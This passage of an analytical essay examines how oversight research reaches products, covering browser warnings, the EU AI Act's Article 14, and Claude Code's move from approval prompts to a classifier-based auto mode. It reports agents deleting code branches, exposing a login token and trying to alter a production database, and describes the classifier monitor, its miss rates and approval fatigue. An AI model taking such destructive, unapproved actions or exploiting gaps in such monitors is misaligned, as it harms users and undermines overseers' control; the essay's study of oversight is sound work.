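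The team reduced the number of warnings in several ways. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site that someone visits regularly. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router or a company's internal pages, where an attacker would already have to be on the same network. Google also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic to switch to HTTPS. In a trial on a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Google then turned the setting on in April 2026 for more than a billion people who had chosen extra protection, and six months later for everyone else.

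Thompson and colleagues report how often people saw the warning in the trial, but not how often they heeded it. The trial is therefore better evidence that people can tolerate the default than that it protects them.

The order of the work is worth copying. The team removed most of the reasons to interrupt people before it started interrupting them, and checked the number of warnings per person before release. A team building an agent could set a similar limit, such as no more than five prompts a day for the median user, and then use undo, sandboxes and narrower tools to meet it. The number five is arbitrary, but any limit would force the team to decide which prompts matter.

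The weakness of defaults is that one company decides for everybody. Chrome's users can turn the warning off, and administrators can manage it for their organisations. Anthropic made a similar choice for many developers when it changed the default mode of Claude Code.

### Putting the finding in a shared component

Few researchers work for a company that makes a browser. A component library is a more modest way to reach many products, because designers and engineers already build with these libraries and a good component saves them time.

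Component libraries can also spread a problem unintentionally. In Chrome's redesigned warning, the button for turning back had the blue style that Google uses for the main action across its products. Felt and colleagues chose it because people would recognise it as the default choice. If a company's standard dialog gives that style to whichever button confirms an action, an engineer who uses the dialog for an agent's prompt will get a bright "Allow" and a pale "Cancel", and every product that copies the prompt will present approval as the default choice.

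The library's owners could fix this with a separate approval component. It could give both buttons the same visual weight and require the engineer to state what the action will change and whether the user can undo it. If the action is easy to undo, the component could carry it out and show an "Undo" button instead of a prompt. This puts part of the habituation finding into code, so a team in a hurry would follow it without reading anything.

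However, an engineer who doesn't know whether an action can be undone may enter whatever makes the component work, and the approval prompt will be missing where it was needed. Teams that stay on an old version won't receive corrections. As with the fairness toolkits, a ready-made component can keep a team from asking whether it has chosen the right problem. The evidence for this route is indirect, so a library's owners should test an approval component with planted errors before offering it to everyone.

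### What Article 14 requires

Law can reach companies that would never adopt a safeguard voluntarily. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main legal requirement for human oversight in Europe. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The oversight has to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people who do it must be able to:

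- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties overlap with the conditions for good oversight in the theory Faas and colleagues used, especially power over the outcome and knowledge of the system.

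Automation bias is a rare example of a behavioural finding that reached a statute, though part of the finding was lost. Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness of the danger didn't keep the students in the phone experiment alert. A company could show its staff a slide about automation bias and still have a prompt that nobody reads.

The article leaves almost every design decision open, including when a system must ask for approval, how many requests one person can handle, and what share of errors an overseer should catch. This makes sense for a law that covers both exam grading and border control, and a fixed rule about prompts would soon be out of date. The word "effectively" gives a conscientious team a reason to measure whether oversight works, but a less conscientious team may treat having a stop button as enough.

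Article 14 also leaves out many agents. A coding agent that edits a company's files isn't normally a high-risk system, though an agent that ranks job applicants probably is. A designer therefore has to ask the company's lawyers how customers will use the product before assuming that the article does or doesn't apply.

The requirement isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duties are unchanged for the eight categories of stand-alone systems. AI agents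 have been common products for less than seven years, the time the Act will take to go from the European Commission's proposal in 2021 to full effect in 2028. Those dates come from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated this October.

### Standards for agents

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the law omits. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on human oversight. A company that follows the finished standards can presume it meets the matching legal requirements. The work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay.

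The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In the 2023 version, NIST advises organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, which is sensible but doesn't cover how to design a prompt. NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. Its stated priorities were security, identity and the ability of agents to work together. These matter for oversight because a system can't limit an agent's permissions unless it can identify the agent. But they don't cover how often an agent should ask a person for approval.

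Researchers can still influence such standards while committees are drafting them. A standard could require a company to report how many planted bad actions its overseers stop, and let the company design the interface. That would be more useful than requiring a confirmation before every significant action, which could legally oblige companies to use a design that causes approval fatigue.

### Whether regulation makes people pay attention

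A law may change behaviour before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues argue that regulators can use what they call the signalling power of anticipated regulation, which encourages companies to build up staff and expertise in advance. This fits the earlier interviews in which organisations acted mainly under pressure from journalists or regulators.

It is much harder to tell how much regulation contributed to the growth in awareness that the same review describes. Interest in AI rose everywhere during those years, and companies created specialist jobs for several reasons. About 80% of the 161 papers included participants in the United States and under 40% included any in Britain or the rest of Europe, so the papers aren't well suited to isolating the effect of a European law. The delay to the AI Act offers a possible test. If companies were preparing because of the deadline, their oversight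 work should have slowed after July 2026 in products the Act covers, compared with similar products it doesn't cover.

Awareness of a law can also produce paperwork instead of better design. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedure and to write rules that companies can carry out. An inspector reviewing an approval prompt could ask for user test results as well as a description of the prompt.

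### Instructions for the AI tools that build interfaces

AI tools now write a good deal of interface code, and they can load instructions when they start work. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (Conklin, Capra and North, October 2026) proposes writing HCI knowledge as skill files, which are text documents that state when the advice applies, what to do and how to check the result. An AI tool loads a skill file when the file's description matches the task, and anyone can read or edit the file without retraining a model.

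They plan seven files. One covers the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten general rules for interfaces, including a requirement that users can reverse every destructive action. Five others cover accessibility, the appearance of controls, adaptation to a user's abilities, showing only what the user needs, and direct manipulation of objects on the screen. The seventh covers sharing control between people and AI. Under its rules, every action that affects the world must be confirmed, reversible and recorded, with a visible sign of the system's confidence.

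An agent that followed that last file literally would cause approval fatigue. To rename 40 files, it would ask for approval 40 times, even though the user could undo each change. The file is based on principles that Eric Horvitz published in 1999, which call for weighing the benefit of an interruption against the disruption it causes. Elsewhere in their paper, Conklin and colleagues describe uncertainty as a reason for the AI to ask instead of acting, which is closer to Horvitz's principles. They lost the condition about uncertainty when they reduced the principles to one sentence, so a tool that read only the file would not receive it.

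The files could also conflict. One requires the tool to show as little as possible, while the file on sharing control adds up to four elements to each action. When Google's team faced a similar conflict in rewriting the SSL warning, it discussed the choice and measured the result. A model that loads seven files at once will make such choices in seconds, and the person who receives the interface may never find out about them.

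A more careful file for approval prompts might read:

An interface should ask a person to approve an agent's action only if the user cannot undo it. For other actions, the agent should proceed and the interface should offer "Undo". The prompt should name what will change, and "Allow" should not be more prominent than "Refuse". Designers should check that every irreversible action has a prompt and that no reversible action has one. They should also test with users whether people still read the prompt after a month, because automated checks cannot establish this.

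The instruction about the buttons applies Chrome's result to a different situation, so it is only a reasonable guess. The last paragraph is there because a tool could pass every automatic check and still produce a prompt that people ignore.

Conklin and colleagues report no test of the skill files, and they plan to release their first library over the next year. They argue that the files would apply the advice to every part of every interface, while a human designer sometimes forgets to. That is plausible for accessibility rules such as colour contrast, which software can already check. It is less certain for advice that needs judgment, since a language model can misapply or overlook an instruction. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably prove that an interface is good, even when a person designed it. They hope that researchers will develop files for checking interfaces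 as well as building them.

An easy first test would be to have an AI tool build the same 50 agent interfaces with and without the file above, then have people who don't know which is which count the unnecessary and missing prompts. The versions without the file are needed because current models were trained on a lot of writing about interface design and may already follow some of the advice. If the file helps, the next step would be to give a few of the interfaces to users for several weeks and plant bad actions among the good ones.

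## A worked case: approval prompts in a coding agent

The recommendation that a person should approve an agent's consequential actions beforehand has gone through all of these steps in a single product, Claude Code. Anthropic built the approval prompts, measured how people used them, and then stopped showing most of them by default.

### The recommendation

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues discuss asking users to approve an agent's actions. They imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. One safeguard is to require the user's approval for decisions where even a small chance of a mistake is unacceptable, such as a large, irreversible payment. They call this a standard method, so a company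 could have built approval prompts without reading their paper.

They also anticipated most of what later went wrong. They wrote that users who must approve many decisions have less time to think about each one. They asked how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and mentioned minimum review times as a possible answer. For actions that are easier to reverse, they proposed a record that the user could check afterwards. They also suggested that a second AI system could check the agent when people lacked the time, though they were unsure how useful this would be. These points are spread over several sections of the paper, and a designer who remembered only "ask for approval" would have missed them all.

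### What Claude Code asked people to approve

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is much broader than the recommendation, which was limited to consequential actions. Anthropic doesn't explain why that limit disappeared, but a rule that covers every command is easier to program than one that requires judgment about which commands matter.

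Most approval prompts probably don't matter much. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. A model classified the actions, which came from agents that other companies had built. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a project's files, so irreversible actions would make up a larger share of its prompts than of its actions. Even so, most prompts must have concerned something the user could undo.

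Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's August announcement of the new default. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 of them were fine.

The figure for plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts a task, and users reject 39% of these plans. They probably reject many of them because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger. But the rejections show that people will stop and disagree with the agent when it asks about something they understand and care about.

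By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February, found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

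Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

This may well be right, but the data allow other explanations. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. The reasons people gave the agent for interrupting it were also mostly unrelated to safety. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping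 a dangerous action. Interruptions are therefore weak evidence that people prevent harm, though they are good evidence that people follow the agent's work.

### Auto mode and its path to becoming the default

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action can go ahead. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect the decision. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second review.

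In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to grant full administrative control. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip all the checks. It conceded that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, the change was "arguably a regression". Auto mode's classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier had also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic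 trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it. Less than five months after the March recommendation, auto mode became the default, including for people who read every prompt carefully.

The table starts with the preview, which Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
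| 23–27 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a preview, first on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Anthropic adds the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | Anthropic lets customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms switch it on |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| After 11 September | A new version makes it the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, whatever the plan |
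| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |
| 4 December | A new version ends scripted runs with an error if auto mode can't check an action |

Hall's *PSA* (2026), a notice on the news site 9to5Mac, confirmed the August change on the day it took effect. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, records that the change was extended to other plans in version 2.1.283. Anthropic's release notes had reached only version 2.1.269 by 11 September. Users and administrators can still choose another mode. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), written in Japanese, describes the December change, which matters because a scripted run has no user to ask. The same version shortened the permission prompts for shell commands, so Anthropic is still working on the prompts even though it now shows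 them less often.

The documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. It also lists actions that no mode normally approves automatically, including deleting certain critical folders. The list is closer than the old default to what Shavit and colleagues described, because it singles out a few actions with serious consequences.

In a version Anthropic released on 1 July, the agent would also make a decision itself and carry on if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds, the programmer Alders (2026) reported in *Claude Code*. Within about two weeks, Anthropic released a version that made this behaviour optional. That version also renamed the mode with approval prompts from "default" to "Manual", several weeks before that mode stopped being the default.

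### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is an experiment comparing people with the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

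Anthropic reports that people caught 143 of the commands and the classifier caught 937. It also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the old prompts to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, so the table gives even a cautious company little reason to use both. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, people refused six, or about 5%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have refused about 16. Users would have had to answer every prompt to catch the six extra commands.

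Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the experiment is much weaker evidence about the classifier than about people, because the classifier would have judged the same commands repeatedly.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than developers' own reports. However, some of the drop may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

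However, fatigue within the session explains little of the gap between people and the classifier. If people had kept refusing 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and still missed more than 870. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "yes" from other work. But on these numbers, showing fewer prompts, the usual advice from research on habituation, would not have been nearly enough.

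The testers may not have recognised the danger. The students in the phone experiment did much better at first, but they knew which permissions to refuse, while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the contrast is a good reason to test prompts that describe a command's effect in plain language.

### What the comparison leaves open

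The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. This may have made them look more careless than people are in ordinary use, as happened in laboratory studies of browser warnings. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave with their own code. The classifier's ranking above people is more reliable, since people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match it.

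A classifier also has to let harmless commands through, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks is reassuring, though it comes from an earlier test on the company's own employees. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. These were sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live service's database. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

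These sessions involved people's actual work, but auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have been more skilled or had different tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have had the higher rate of harm overall. Auto mode sessions may also run longer and include more actions, which would make a comparison by session unfair to auto mode.

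Anthropic benefits if people accept the result, because it sells access to models that can work for hours and approval prompts interrupt them. At companies that had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although enthusiastic users may have been more productive anyway. In most of the release decisions described earlier, safety delayed the company or limited its growth. Here, the option that did better in the safety tests was also better for business, which probably helps explain why it became the default so quickly. That commercial benefit is also a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Outside firms tested the classifier's resistance to attack, but they didn't compare it with people answering prompts in those tests.

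A different kind of check might work better than either option in the comparison. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that automated approvers that judge only a command's text can miss harm that depends on the files the command uses.

Anthropic compared its classifier with its existing prompts, which appeared often and displayed commands that many people may not have understood. The experiment's largest omission is that it didn't test better prompts, such as ones that appear only for risky actions, explain the consequences or group related actions into a plan. The results are strong evidence against the existing prompts, but they don't show that a classifier is better than every way of asking people.

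### Whether people are indispensable

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 agent products, argue that no model can replace people in decisions about an agent's security. They give five reasons:

1. Users' requests are too imprecise to serve as a standard for judging what an agent does.
2. Some ambiguities are impossible for any model to resolve, because only the user has the missing information.
3. A model that guards another model can have the same weaknesses.
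4. People who state their intentions directly are more reliable than a model that infers them.
5. Every product in the survey kept people involved, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

They don't defend the prompts that products use now. They call current human participation "broken" and describe users as "OK-button machines". Their solution is to ask people better questions and ask less often, as browser makers did when they redesigned their security warnings. (They overstate how badly the old warnings worked. They write that people click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, well above the rates that browser makers recorded, and the study they cite is about alarms that security analysts receive.)

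The fifth reason is now the most out of date. The survey runs to April 2026, when auto mode was already in preview. In August, auto mode became the default in one of the survey's main examples. OpenAI's Codex, another of its examples, has a similar option called Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives the final approval, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. People can still write rules and change the mode in both products, but in auto mode the model decides whether an ordinary action goes ahead.

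Anthropic's data also weaken the fourth reason. Clicking "yes" expresses an intention only if the person has understood the question, and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Written rules can have the same problem. Someone who allows every Python program probably wants the prompts to stop and hasn't judged every Python program safe. Auto mode ignores rules this broad. The argument works better for prohibitions. A rule that the agent must never touch the production database is clear, and Claude Code enforces such rules in every mode.

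The third reason is about design as much as principle. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way for the agent's mistakes to spread to it, and the classifier did well in the experiment. But Wang and colleagues are right that even with a better model, one model still depends on another.

The first two reasons still hold. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) may or may not want it to overwrite earlier versions of the code. A better model might guess right more often, but only the user knows. The experiment didn't test this, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user intended.

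The experiment therefore answers a narrower question than the one Wang and colleagues raise. It shows that people are bad at spotting a dangerous command among many routine ones and that a classifier can do much better. People still have to say what they want, forbid what must never happen, and answer questions when a request is unclear. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, which users can check against their own goals.

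Anthropic's February suggestion that people can supervise an agent by watching it is less certain. Anthropic promotes auto mode for long tasks that people can leave running, and one customer, Nuro, has research agents that work overnight, when nobody is awake to interrupt them. New users also no longer start by approving actions one by one, as earlier users did, so they may not develop the same sense of when to step in.

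Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is sensible if the reviewers know the system and take their time. But in the company's own experiment, people reviewing commands missed most of the dangerous ones, so a team that follows it should check whether its reviewers do any better.

The remaining disagreement is about who should decide when the classifier objects. Wang and colleagues want people to decide, with help from models. Auto mode can instead block an action and let the agent try something else without asking the user. Asking the user about every block might not be much of a burden. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions include a block, so the prompts might be rare enough that people would read them.

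Users might also approve a command the classifier would have blocked. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked, and if users did the same, most of the protection would be gone. But the testers saw each command among many routine prompts, with no explanation of why the classifier blocked it. Anthropic could repeat the experiment with a group that sees a prompt, with an explanation, only when the classifier flags a command. It already has a harmless way to plant the commands, so the main cost would be hiring more testers.

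### Which steps the recommendation passed

The recommendation pulls against the finding about repeated prompts, and this table follows both.

| Step | People should approve consequential actions | People stop reading frequent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Passed in 2023, though the idea was older | Passed years earlier, for phone and computer warnings |
| Advice | Passed, in the same paper | Passed, since Shavit and colleagues warned about hurried approvals |
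| A designer's attention | Passed, but the source is unknown | Passed by March 2026, when Anthropic described approval fatigue |
| A design | Partly lost, because Claude Code asked about every file write and shell command | Passed, though Anthropic replaced most prompts instead of improving them |
| Release decision | Passed, as the default | Passed, and became the default in less than five months |
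| Daily use | Mostly failed, as users approved nearly everything or turned the prompts off | Uncertain, because nobody has compared the modes with randomly assigned users |

Shavit and colleagues recommended requiring approval for consequential actions, but the design left out "consequential", the most important word, and asked for approval of everything. This produced the fatigue they had warned about. The replacement, a second AI system that checks the first, resembles another suggestion in their paper. In a sense, Anthropic moved from one of their recommendations to another, though it may not have got either from them.

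The public record suggests that Anthropic changed the product because of its own data. In March, it justified auto mode with its users' approval rate and an internal log of incidents in which agents had deleted code branches, exposed an engineer's login token and tried to alter a production database. In August, it added the experiment and the data from real sessions. Neither post mentions the research on security warnings or the paper by Shavit and colleagues. The February study of autonomy does cite that paper, in a footnote listing work that the researchers found helpful. So at least some Anthropic researchers studying how people use agents had read it before auto mode came out, but the footnote isn't evidence that the paper influenced the design.

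Published research could still have influenced the product without being cited. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" without explaining where it came from, and the idea is much older than coding agents. People who work on a product can also bring knowledge of research with them. Nicholas Carlini, who contributed to the August post, was also an author of CaMeL, the research design that influenced Chrome's agent. Outsiders can't tell how much such knowledge mattered. Someone on the Claude Code team would have to say when they first learned that people stop reading prompts, and whether they learned it from a paper, a colleague or their own users.
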